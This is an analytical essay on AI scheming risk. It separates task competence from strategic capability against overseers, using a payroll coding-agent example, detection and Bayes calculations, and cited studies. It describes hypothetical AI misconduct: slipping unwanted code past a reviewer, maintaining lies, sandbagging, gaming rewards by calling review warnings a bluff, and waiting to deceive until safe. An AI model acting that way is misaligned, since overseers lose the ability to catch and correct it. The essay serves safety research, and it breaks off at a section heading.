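# Task Competence and Strategic Capability Against an Overseer

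## Two kinds of ability and the terms needed to discuss them

An AI system can be very good at the work people give it and poor at deceiving or outwitting the people who watch it, or the other way round. Researchers who worry that AI systems might work against their developers need to distinguish the two abilities, because the first makes a system useful and the second determines how much trouble it could cause before anyone stopped it.

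Suppose a company gives a coding agent (an AI model that can read files, edit them and run programs on its own) a payroll program that miscalculates overtime. The agent finds and repairs the fault, and the program passes its tests. The company now has good evidence that the agent can fix programs. Suppose also that a competent engineer reads every change before it goes live. The repair provides almost no evidence about whether she would have noticed if the agent had slipped in something the company did not want. The agent had to understand the program to fix the overtime rule, but to get an unwanted change past the engineer, it would also need some grasp of what she knows, what she is likely to check and what she would do if she grew suspicious, which the repair did not test.

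Task competence is skill at the work that people openly assign to a model. Researchers assess it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, and with task-length measures, which rate a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. Strategic capability is skill at getting an outcome that an overseer would prevent if they understood what was happening. The overseer is whoever checks the model's conduct and can respond, whether people, other AI systems, or both. In the payroll case, the overseer is the engineer and any automated checks that run before she looks.

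A monitor is one part of oversight. It reads a model's actions or reasoning and flags what looks wrong. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), which examines how well a monitor can follow one language model, defines the monitor's task as using an agent's outputs to predict some property of its actions, such as whether an action might be harmful. A flag doesn't stop an action by itself, so if nobody reads the flag, the model can succeed without fooling the monitor.

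The definition of strategic capability excludes honest persuasion and plain error, though both can resemble it. An agent that openly argues for a new database and wins on honest grounds is excluded because its manager understands what is going on. A bug that slips through review is an outcome the reviewer would have prevented, but it is excluded because no skill at evasion put it there. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish error from strategic deception using the example of a model that falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The same statement could have several explanations. The model may lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence, it may have learned in training that agreement earns reward, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief serves. Shi and colleagues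 call the deception strategic only where there is functional evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selects the misleading output on that basis. They treat this as a matter of degree, and counting false statements cannot settle it.

### Scheming

Scheming is conduct in which a model covertly and deliberately pursues a goal its developer did not intend, while appearing to cooperate. Strategic capability is the skill that would make that conduct succeed. In a talk on the work of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, the group's Alexander Meinke sets out what a model needs in order to scheme (Meinke, in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*). The model must have a goal and pursue it coherently. It must understand that its developers did not intend the goal and are watching closely enough to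 impede open pursuit of it. It must also conclude that it should therefore undermine them. None of these conditions requires skill at undermining the developers, so a model can scheme even if it does so badly.

Studies define scheming differently, which matters when comparing them. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a search for real incidents in public sources, counts any covert misalignment as scheming and labels misalignment that isn't covert "scheming-related". The guide for annotators in *SchemeArena* (2026) requires both a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power and deliberate concealment. A coding agent that covertly gets around a block on deleting files because the block is in the way of its task counts as scheming only under the first definition. That broader definition is more useful for questions about skill, since an agent may need much the same skill to hide a shortcut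 as to hide something worse.

These terms can lead a reader to imagine a plotting mind. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares early scheming research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which devoted researchers read too much into their animals' behaviour and relied on anecdote. The paper calls for control conditions, clearer theory and less mentalistic language, without dismissing the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows one way to meet part of this request. It defines deception and related capabilities purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assumptions about consciousness. Words such as "hide" and "pursue" can be read in this behavioural sense throughout.

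### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Whether a model could get something past its overseer is separate from its propensity, which is how likely it is to try. Summerfield and colleagues illustrate the difference with shutdown. A system might try to avoid being switched off without knowing how to reach the relevant commands, which is propensity without capability. Another might competently block the shutdown when told to but show no tendency to do so otherwise.

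The two also behave differently as quantities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula in psychological testing, in which the chance of success on a task depends on the test-taker's ability $\theta$ and the task's difficulty $b$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1, and $a$ sets how steeply it climbs. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability never hurts. Propensities do not work like that, because a task can punish too much of a tendency as well as too little. So Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each task a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$ and multiply two curves together, with $A$ scaling the peak to 1:

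$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

One test question offers a choice of 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, or a 1% chance of 500 dollars. On average these pay 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so the second option is best. A reckless system picks the 1% chance of 500 dollars and an over-cautious one picks the certain 10 dollars, though both may be able to calculate the averages. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the second formula reduces to the first. In the experiments, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone. The traits tested were mild (a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge), and it is an open question whether the approach would work as well for a tendency to scheme.

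Opportunity is what the model's surroundings allow. If the payroll agent can propose changes but isn't permitted to install them, it has fewer ways to use its skill at evasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as requiring sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and an enabling deployment environment. It describes that environment by how critical the connected systems are, what resources and channels the AI can reach, and which actions it is permitted to take.

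Other bodies make a similar division but use different names and draw the boundaries in different places. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an outside assessment of AI agents used inside four large developers, uses the terms means, motive and opportunity, where opportunity covers whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, lists the capability to evade human oversight among model capabilities and the level of human oversight among "affordances", its word for the model's configuration and setting. Some overlap is hard to avoid because the success of an evasion depends on both the evader and the oversight, so part of what one scheme counts as the model's means, another counts as its opportunity.

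Propensity can also distort the measurement of capability. Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test, so a low score can come from a weak model or from a capable one that is holding back. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, can likewise distort the measurement of propensity, because a model that behaves well when tested may not behave well elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute tests for sandbagging and self-replication, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts in a separate category as prerequisites for evading human control.

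### The four combinations

Each ability can be high or low, so there are four cases. The right-hand column describes what each kind of system could do if it tried, not whether it would try.

| Task competence | Strategic capability | What an overseer should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Poor work, and misconduct that ordinary checking brings to light |
| High | Low | Good work, and clumsy misconduct that careful review usually catches |
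| Low | High | Poor work, perhaps with a flattering account of it that the overseer believes |
| High | High | Good work whatever goal the system pursues, so a clean review settles little |

The third row has familiar human examples, such as the charming contractor who cannot lay bricks. This combination probably has limits, though. An agent that cannot write working code cannot write a working unwanted change either, so strategic success in technical settings requires some task competence. In the fourth row, an honest system and a scheming one may hand in the same work, so the overseer needs other evidence to tell them apart. Real systems will fall between the rows. For example, METR judged that developers' internal agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means to start small unauthorised operations, but not to make them highly robust.

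### Strategic against whom?

Whether the overtime rule works doesn't depend on who reviews it, but the meaning of "low" and "high" in the table's second column depends on the reviewer. The same coding agent may be strong against a tired engineer with two thousand lines to read before she goes home, and hopeless against a team with a week to spare, a second AI model to help and a full log of the agent's actions.

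Chess players have a way of scoring skill that exists only against opponents, the Elo rating, and Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, apply it to oversight. They give each model two scores, one for its play as the overseer ($E_G$) and one for its play as the evader ($E_H$). The overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

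A hypothetical evader with a score of 1200 would lose to an overseer at 1400 about 76% of the time and to an overseer at 1000 about 24% of the time. Engels and colleagues keep a model's overseer and evader scores separate from its general ability and use experiments to find out how they are related. Their approach can also quantify the capability gap, which is the difference in ability between an overseer and the model it oversees on a stated measure.

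A single score for strategic capability leaves out the overseer's time, tools and access to records, all of which affect the result. A score measured when the overseer has a week for review does not apply when the overseer has only an afternoon. A claim that a model has high strategic capability is therefore incomplete without a description of the overseer and the overseer's resources. The claim can also become true without any change in the model, for instance if the company halves the time it allows for review.

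This dependence on the opponent is one reason developers test safeguards with a red team, a group of people who play the adversary, often with AI help. The stand-in argument is that if the red team failed, the model would fail too. This argument can form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting.

### The proposal to watch for "strategically superhuman" agents

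If strategic skill is what makes an AI system dangerous to its overseers, then the usual milestones may be the wrong ones to watch. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes that case. Terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", it argues, are agnostic by design about which capabilities matter. The essay proposes to watch instead for "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning agents "better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action". Among humans, the author associates the relevant skills with world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen, and lists at least these:

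- accurate modelling and prediction of the world in some broad domain, above all of individual people and groups
- social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building
- robust planning and resource acquisition over years, with the ability to adjust as situations change

On this view, an AI system could be dangerous while still well short of general intelligence. It would not matter if it were worse than a person at physically solving a Rubik's Cube, because it could pay or persuade someone to do it. The author expects that AI will not pose an existential risk before agents reach human level in strategy, but probably will soon after. The author also accepts that the reverse case is possible in principle, where AI systems rapidly improve themselves at research but still fall short in strategy because they have had too little live contact with people to learn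 from.

A commenter pointed out a problem with the definition. People with AI help are more capable than people without it, so if "the best groups of humans" includes groups with such help, the threshold rises as AI improves, and AI might never cross it however powerful it became. If the definition means unaided humans, the threshold stays fixed, but crossing it no longer shows that humanity has lost control, because people with AI tools might still outmatch the agent. The author accepted a moving threshold, replying that human strategic capacity changes anyway. Crowdfunding, for example, made new kinds of coordination possible. The commenter answered that the obvious solution was then to keep the threshold above AI's capability. The author agreed that this was possible in principle but did not have much hope for it, because AI systems could adopt many of the same aids, though direct links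 between brains and computers would be an exception.

The objection is a bigger problem for using the proposal as a warning threshold than for using it to describe the danger. A contest is relative, so a measure of it should change when either side improves. But if the threshold depends on human tools, testing the model alone cannot show whether it has been reached, and the essay's author concedes that the concept still needs to be crisper. Another commenter asked about a small agent on a laptop with hardly any money. The author replied that it would not qualify, since the definition concerns action in a real situation and therefore includes the resources to act, which makes opportunity part of capability.

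The standard is also far higher than the one most overseers need to worry about. To get an unwanted change into the payroll program, an agent only has to outdo one engineer on one afternoon, which it could do while still far below the best groups of humans.

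## What strategic capability consists of, and why task training may not supply it

Even getting one unwanted change past one engineer takes several abilities. The coding agent has to understand that it is an AI system whose work someone reviews, and work out what the engineer knows and expects. Its account of the work has to stay consistent when she asks about it a week later. It has to recognise when an attempt is too risky, and if it goes ahead, it has to complete many steps without giving itself away. Training that rewards a model for correct results on assigned work exercises some of these abilities much more than others.

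### Knowing one's situation

*Taken out of context* (2023) defines a model as situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of those stages it is currently in, and knows that all this applies to itself. The paper illustrates the last condition with an example in which Brad Pitt wakes with amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He learns facts about Brad Pitt without realising that they are about him. A language model could likewise recite how companies test language models without applying any of it to its current conversation.

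A model in that position would have no reason to hide anything, because it would not connect the existence of overseers with its own conduct. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) accordingly treats situational awareness as a plausible precondition for an AI system to gain power against its developers' intentions.

Repairing an overtime rule doesn't require any of this knowledge, but some of it seems to come with ordinary training. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of test sessions and of real use and asked which were which. The models' AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing scores 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

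Model size alone does not explain such gains. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran a similar test on 37 open models and found that ten times as many parameters added only about 0.07 to the score. Instruction tuning, which trains a raw text predictor to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17. But when the test put the content of real requests in the format of benchmark questions, and the reverse, the best score fell from 0.71 to 0.62 and several of the stronger models dropped to about chance. Those models had mostly been recognising the layout of an exam, which would not help a coding agent work out who reads its changes.

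### Modelling the overseer

The engineer knows the overtime rule by heart, has never opened the logging code, and expects a short list of changes because the agent told her the fault was small. An agent that tried to mislead her would need some idea of what she knows and expects, and of how its next action would change that. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others "theory of mind".

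Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models can make a character believe something, which is harder than answering questions about what a character believes. The model moved objects and sent characters in and out of rooms, so that each character saw some events and missed others. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform human participants. False beliefs were harder to produce than true ones for every model and for the humans. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high with false beliefs as with true ones. However, the characters were easy to manage because they went where the model sent them, took no actions of their own and never grew suspicious.

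Opponents who adapt are a harder test. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had models play repeated hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs the researchers could read exactly. In each round both players chose one of two options, and the seeker won if the choices matched; otherwise the hider won. Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on good moves improved its play in both roles. Yet when the researchers asked a model trained this way what its opponent believed, its estimates had a larger average error than a constant guess of 50%. The model had learned to play better without learning to track its opponent's beliefs, at least in a form it could report.

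GPT-5.4, a far stronger model though no longer a new one, showed a related weakness. It picked the best move in 67% of decisions, and in 96% when Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's true beliefs. When it had to infer those beliefs from the history of play, its reports of them were again worse than a constant guess. The samples were small (54 decisions in the first of these tests), but other research points the same way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from the benchmark literature that neither larger models nor standard reasoning aids reliably improve strategic behaviour in social settings.

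Training on assigned tasks may not teach a model much about working out what an overseer suspects. People who want help usually explain what they want and correct the model when it misunderstands, so they tell it much of what it needs to know about them. An overseer has no such reason to tell a scheming model what she suspects.

### Keeping an account consistent

Suppose the agent tells the engineer on Monday that it changed only the overtime rule. If that is true, it can answer later questions by rereading the files. If it is false, an answer based on the files could expose the lie, so the agent must remember both what it did and what it said, and keep each new answer consistent with its earlier ones and with anything the engineer can check herself. Long projects do train agents to remember earlier decisions and avoid contradicting them, but agents can do this mostly by relying on an honest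 record.

False promises also make consistency hard to maintain, since later conduct can expose them. Shi and colleagues class them as a form of deception that only a goal-directed system can commit, and list comparing stated intentions with later actions as one way to detect it. Their example is Meta's CICERO, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy and betrayed allies in ways it had planned beforehand.

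Direct measurements of this ability are scarce. The closest come from *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025), which set four models to deceive another model in two games. In one, a restaurant consultant can earn a commission by steering a tourist away from the restaurant the tourist would prefer, sometimes with a shared record of past consultations. Most models succeeded almost every time when told to deceive. Pham also had another model count tactics in the deceivers' written reasoning, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes doubled down on earlier deceptions even when it had not been told to deceive. This count measures whether a model intends to maintain a deception. The study does not test whether the deception would fool an engineer with access to the logs, because the deceived models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, had only the conversation to go on.

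### Judging when an attempt is worth its risk

A schemer under competent oversight will often do best by doing nothing. An agent that is skilled at deception but poor at judging when to hold back would expose itself through attempts it should not have made.

Bargaining offers a rough parallel, because a good negotiator has to know when to walk away. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes negotiations in which the buyer and the seller each had a secret limit price. In some scenarios the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so the only sensible outcome was no deal. Leading models accepted deals that lost them money and failed to walk away from hopeless negotiations. Bergemann and colleagues blame these failures on training that rewards fluency and agreeableness.

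Their own attempt to train better negotiators ran into a similar problem. Smaller models trained to imitate good examples roughly doubled their share of the gains but closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well, then restored the number of deals but lowered their share. The reward didn't distinguish sensible refusals from foolish acceptances, so the models learned to close deals. Much ordinary task training probably has the same bias, since an agent asked to fix a payroll program seldom earns any reward for deciding to leave it alone.

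The judgement also depends on estimating how likely someone is to check. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a warning of human review did not completely stop a late reinforcement learning checkpoint from gaming its task. It sometimes reasoned that the warning was a bluff because the dataset was too large for anyone to review. That may well be a sound guess during training, where a wrong guess only loses some reward, but an engineer who reads every change would catch an agent with the same habit.

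### Retries and the cost of being noticed

The common cause in these examples is the kind of feedback available. When the payroll agent's repair fails a test, it reads the error message and tries again, and its developers can run the same exercise thousands of times with a clear score for each run. Much of the evidence for rapid progress comes from tasks like this. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points out that the tasks METR used to measure how long a job agents can complete could all be scored automatically and involved no other agents. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that agents at the time struggled when feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information themselves, and METR's 2026 assessment again found agents weaker where trial and error is risky.

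A failed attempt against an overseer can end all further attempts, because she may restrict the agent, retrain it or shut it down. Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Take a task on which each try has a 30% chance of success. With ten free retries, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

Now suppose that an overseer notices each failure half the time, and that notice ends the matter. Each try has three possible results: success (30%), a failure that she notices (35%) and a failure that she misses (35%). A missed failure leaves the agent where it was, free to try again, so the eventual result depends only on whether success or notice comes first:

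$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 0.46$$

The agent's skill on any one try is unchanged, but its chance of eventual success has fallen from 97% to 46%. (The 46% assumes unlimited tries, though a cap of ten would barely change it.) If the overseer caught only one failure in ten, the chance would be about 81%, and if she caught them all, it would be 30%. To get back to 97% when she catches half of all failures, the agent would need to succeed on about 94% of individual tries.

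Both calculations assume that tries are independent, so each has a 30% chance of success whatever happened before. In practice, tries at the same task tend to have the same outcome. In the extreme case, an agent always succeeds at three tasks in ten and always fails at the other seven. Its average is still 30%, but retries don't help, so it succeeds at 30% of tasks with or without an overseer. Real agents fall between this extreme and independence. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, in which repeated runs of the same agent on the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. The 97% figure therefore overstates how often the agent with free retries would succeed.

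Learning between attempts widens the difference further. A coding agent can use an error message to work out what to fix, so its next attempt should have a better chance than the last. An agent working against an overseer often gets no response, which could mean that she missed the attempt or that she is now watching more closely, making the next attempt less likely to succeed.

### Reliability over many steps

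A concealed project will usually take more than one move. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the chance that it gets $t$ steps right in a row is $p^t$. At 99% per step, 100 steps all succeed only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, they all succeed about 90% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps $H_s$ at which the chance of a flawless run falls to a chosen level $s$:

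$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A task with even odds of success can be 69 steps long at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps long at 99.9%. An improvement that looks trivial on a short test can therefore make it feasible to complete a project ten times as long.

The formula treats every error as fatal. This is often wrong in assigned work, because the agent can notice a failed test and repair the damage. It also overstates the risk to an agent working against an overseer who misses some errors. If the engineer notices half of the agent's slips and the others do no harm, the agent's chance of getting through 100 steps at 99% accuracy rises from 37% to 61%. The agent comes closer to needing a flawless run as oversight gets tighter.

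Dropping the independence assumption can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose the 99% is an average over two equally common kinds of project, one on which the agent never errs and one on which it errs on 2% of steps. The chance of 100 clean steps then rises to about 57%, because the errors are concentrated in half the projects. Accuracy that declines during a task lowers the chance, and Sinha and colleagues found such a decline. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named some of the words at every turn, and asked for a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

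The decline came partly from the growing length of the record and partly from errors already in it, since the models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Earlier errors had this effect on larger models too, but largely not on models that reason in writing before they answer. The reasoning version of GPT-5 could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Length also reduces accuracy in other ways. In four experiments on two open reasoning models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps made the same first steps less accurate, apparently mostly because the prompt contained longer lists.

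Published task-length measures leave an agent's reliability uncertain. Ord had proposed estimating it by assuming that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Every agent would then have a half-life, and the tasks it completes 99% of the time would be about a seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. Ord abandoned this assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton indicated that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. Two curves that fit the data about equally well now differ by a factor of twenty on the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time, which Ord considers "deeply uncertain".

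Zhao also questions the falling failure rate. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve, so the curve cannot show how risk changes within a task. An agent's success on half of day-long tasks is therefore weak evidence of whether it could carry out a concealed project under close watch.

### The case that these skills arrive anyway

These gaps in training may not hold strategic capability back for long. A model that reasons well in general can also reason about its overseer, and developers already train models on negotiation, games and long projects, which exercise the neglected abilities directly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) predicted an early form of strategic capability, in which models would use information about themselves when choosing actions because many training tasks would reward doing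 so.

The best evidence comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), which Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They examined a period of o3's reinforcement learning that targeted only capabilities and came before any safety training. Over that period, the share of samples in which the model said it suspected it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests that were not part of the training. On capability tests, the model also reasoned more about grading, reward and oversight in general, even where the total length of its reasoning stayed about the same. These results strongly support the by-product view for attention to oversight. They support it less strongly for skill, because the model was sometimes wrong about what the graders rewarded, and a model can reason about oversight without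 being able to get past it.

The modelling of beliefs shows a hint of the same thing. Slater and colleagues also gave each model a version of their tasks that only required answering questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse at producing a false belief by acting than at answering questions about one. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, so the gap between understanding a belief and acting on that understanding may be closing without special training.

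The argument from feedback applies only to live attempts, and a model can also practise where losing has no consequences. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) first tested five untrained negotiators in trades where only one side knew both limit prices. The informed side regularly misled the other but gained nothing by it. When the seller was the informed side, the buyer still took between 58% and 70% of the gains. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only profit then made a small model, Qwen3-8B, bargain better and less honestly.

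Other training studies support the same conclusion. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that training taught small models to reveal less about their private target price, and that in one bargaining setting the share of messages with firm commitments rose from 3% to 23%. These skills are close to what a schemer would need to withhold what it knows and stick to what it has said. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a buyer trained with a reward that excluded human preferences developed its strategy in four distinct phases.

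It is less clear how far such skill transfers. *SPIRAL* (2025) reports that models which played language games against copies of themselves improved at general reasoning, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, cites a system whose game training carried over to reasoning tasks with several agents. The same survey warns that self-play can create "brittle competence", and *Stratagem* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns "King beats Queen" but nothing useful outside the card game. Xie and colleagues saw something similar in hide-and-seek. One model trained by reinforcement learning averaged 38 points as seeker over 50 rounds against a program that repeats winning moves and switches after losing ones, but it lost about 9 points per match against GPT-5.4. An engineer reading code changes differs from the simple program much more than GPT-5.4 does, and she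 can also look things up.

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* raises the possibility that AI systems might lack enough live contact with people to become superhuman strategists, but does not find it plausible that this would stop them. Oversight may supply some of the missing practice. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that developers turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests, then improve models against them. This could favour models that judge correctly when someone is watching. In that case, a model that was caught would get no second chance, but its failure would help train the next model.

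## Why strategic capability matters most for scheming risk, and the objections

Strategic capability arguably matters more than task competence for scheming risk, mainly because developers can learn only from the misconduct they notice, and a model's strategic capability largely determines how much they miss. A scheming model can do harm only until someone stops it. If it is good at its work but hides badly, its overseers will probably catch it early, which will warn others. A model that hides well can do harm for longer, and it also spoils the evidence people would use to judge its motives.

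### Harm before discovery

Suppose that the payroll agent does scheme, that each unwanted change it makes has the same chance $c$ of catching the engineer's attention, and that the company stops using the agent after the first one she notices. The average number of changes that get past her before then is

$$\frac{1-c}{c}$$

If she notices 90% of unwanted changes, the average is about 0.11 changes per agent. If she notices half, it is one, and if she notices 5%, it is 19. The fall from 90% to 5% multiplies the damage by about 170. Greater task competence could also increase the damage by making each change more harmful, but each would have to become about 170 times as harmful to have the same effect. The formula is crude because it treats all changes as alike and assumes that noticing one stops the harm.

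Some of the harms that worry researchers most require a model to stay undetected for a long time. In *Scheming AIs*, a study of whether training might produce schemers, Carlsmith (2023) is especially concerned about "early undermining", in which a model weakens safety efforts while people still control it. It might plant security flaws to help it escape later, or produce safety research designed to fail in ways that help it. Neither would achieve much if people discovered it soon afterward. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) likewise note that if a system cannot conceal its true objectives, people might easily detect and correct the problem.

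### What a catch is worth

Catching a schemer can have benefits beyond stopping that one system. Carlsmith expects that developers could show others a naturally occurring example of scheming, and could study it in detail, varying the circumstances to learn what produced the behaviour. The simplest response is to stop using the model, which *Catching AIs red-handed*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes as a plausible policy. Since many companies may run copies of the same coding agent, catching it scheming at one company is also evidence about the copies at the others. A clumsy schemer could therefore reduce the overall risk by alerting people while the stakes were low.

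People have long disagreed about whether such a warning will come. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that a weak AI would behave cooperatively until it was too strong to stop, and then pursue its own values. He called this a "treacherous turn". The Alignment Forum's reference page *Treacherous Turn* contrasts this with a 2016 reply by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argued that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly becomes complicated. People sometimes call his scenario a "sordid stumble". If deceiving people is as hard as he thought, the first systems to try it will probably give themselves away.

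This is the weakest part of the argument. A model might be a poor liar but judge risks well enough to know this, in which case it would wait. Carlsmith thinks schemers might avoid any misconduct until they were extremely confident of getting away with it. Overseers would then get no warning, though the model would also do no harm in the meantime.

People may also fail to act on the warning. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* considers cases where developers knowingly keep deploying a scheming model, and Carlsmith leaves open how seriously others would take the evidence. Others can't respond to a catch until they are told about it, and disclosure may be slow. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, reports that OpenAI seems to have known about one incident involving its agents for many months before it became public.

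### How a capable schemer spoils the evidence

Carlsmith contrasts schemers with models that want only a high score on their current task, which are easier to detect. Developers can expose a score-seeker with what he calls an honest test, in which they openly offer a high score for bad behaviour and see whether the model accepts. A score-seeker has no reason to refuse, but a schemer might, because it expects to gain more later by seeming trustworthy. If developers don't know what a schemer wants, they also don't know what to offer it.

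A score-seeker and a schemer can also produce different work, even where a weak supervisor would approve both. Carlsmith compares the score-seeker's output to software that is built to impress a non-technical boss and has bugs elsewhere, and the schemer's to software built to embezzle from the company without the boss noticing.

How much a clean test record should reassure anyone depends on how often a schemer would produce one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows by how much. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before any testing, that a model schemes, and let $q$ be the chance that a schemer passes the tests. If an honest model always passes, then

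$$P(\text{schemes} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi q}{\pi q + (1-\pi)}$$

Take a prior probability of 10%. If a schemer passes only 5% of the time, a clean record lowers the probability to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.05}{0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.9} \approx 0.6\%$$

If a schemer passes 95% of the time, the probability hardly moves:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9} \approx 9.5\%$$

In a batch of 1,000 models, 100 would be schemers and 900 honest. All 900 honest models pass, along with either 5 or 95 schemers, depending on how skilled the schemers are at passing. The test and the clean record are the same in both cases. Task competence affects the result only if it changes $q$.

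Honest models do not always pass, however. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* points out that models sometimes make inexplicable mistakes, so a security flaw in a model's code may be an honest error. If honest models fail 10% of the time, the same prior gives these results:

| How often a schemer passes | Probability of scheming after a pass | Probability of scheming after a failure |
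|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 51% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 95% | 10.5% | 5.3% |

In the bottom row, the schemer is more careful than an honest model, so a pass is weak evidence of scheming and a failure is weak evidence of honesty. An overseer who doesn't know which row applies can't be sure how to interpret either result.

The same Redwood essay estimates how strong the evidence would have to be for a developer to rely on it. In its example, the model has a 20% prior chance of being a schemer, and a procedure that blocks 95% of schemers and 10% of honest models leaves a 1% chance of deploying a schemer. This requires evidence that an honest model is about 20 times as likely to produce as a schemer is. The author thinks behavioural red-teaming (searching hard for inputs that make a model misbehave) might achieve a ratio of 2 but would struggle to reach 10.

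Much of the difficulty comes from doubt about whether the method can detect schemers. If there is a 10% chance that schemers always pass a certain kind of test, then with the earlier 10% prior on scheming, no number of clean results from such tests can bring the probability of scheming below about 1.1%.

Repeating a test also filters out the least skilled schemers first. Suppose that half of all schemers pass a given test 5% of the time and the other half pass 95% of the time, for an average of 50%. An evaluator who treated each test as an independent coin toss would estimate about a 0.01% chance that a model that passed ten tests is scheming. The correct figure is about 3.2%, and nearly all the remaining schemers are skilled ones.

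These calculations cover only evidence from behaviour, and overseers may have other kinds. Balesni and colleagues distinguish models that can scheme only in plainly readable reasoning from those that can disguise the reasoning or do it without writing anything down. A monitor that reads the reasoning could catch the first kind of model even if its actions looked innocent. But Hobbhahn (2026), who runs Apollo Research, warns in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, also makes detection harder.

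A clean record also covers only the stage of development at which it was collected. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development.

### Serious harm without concealment

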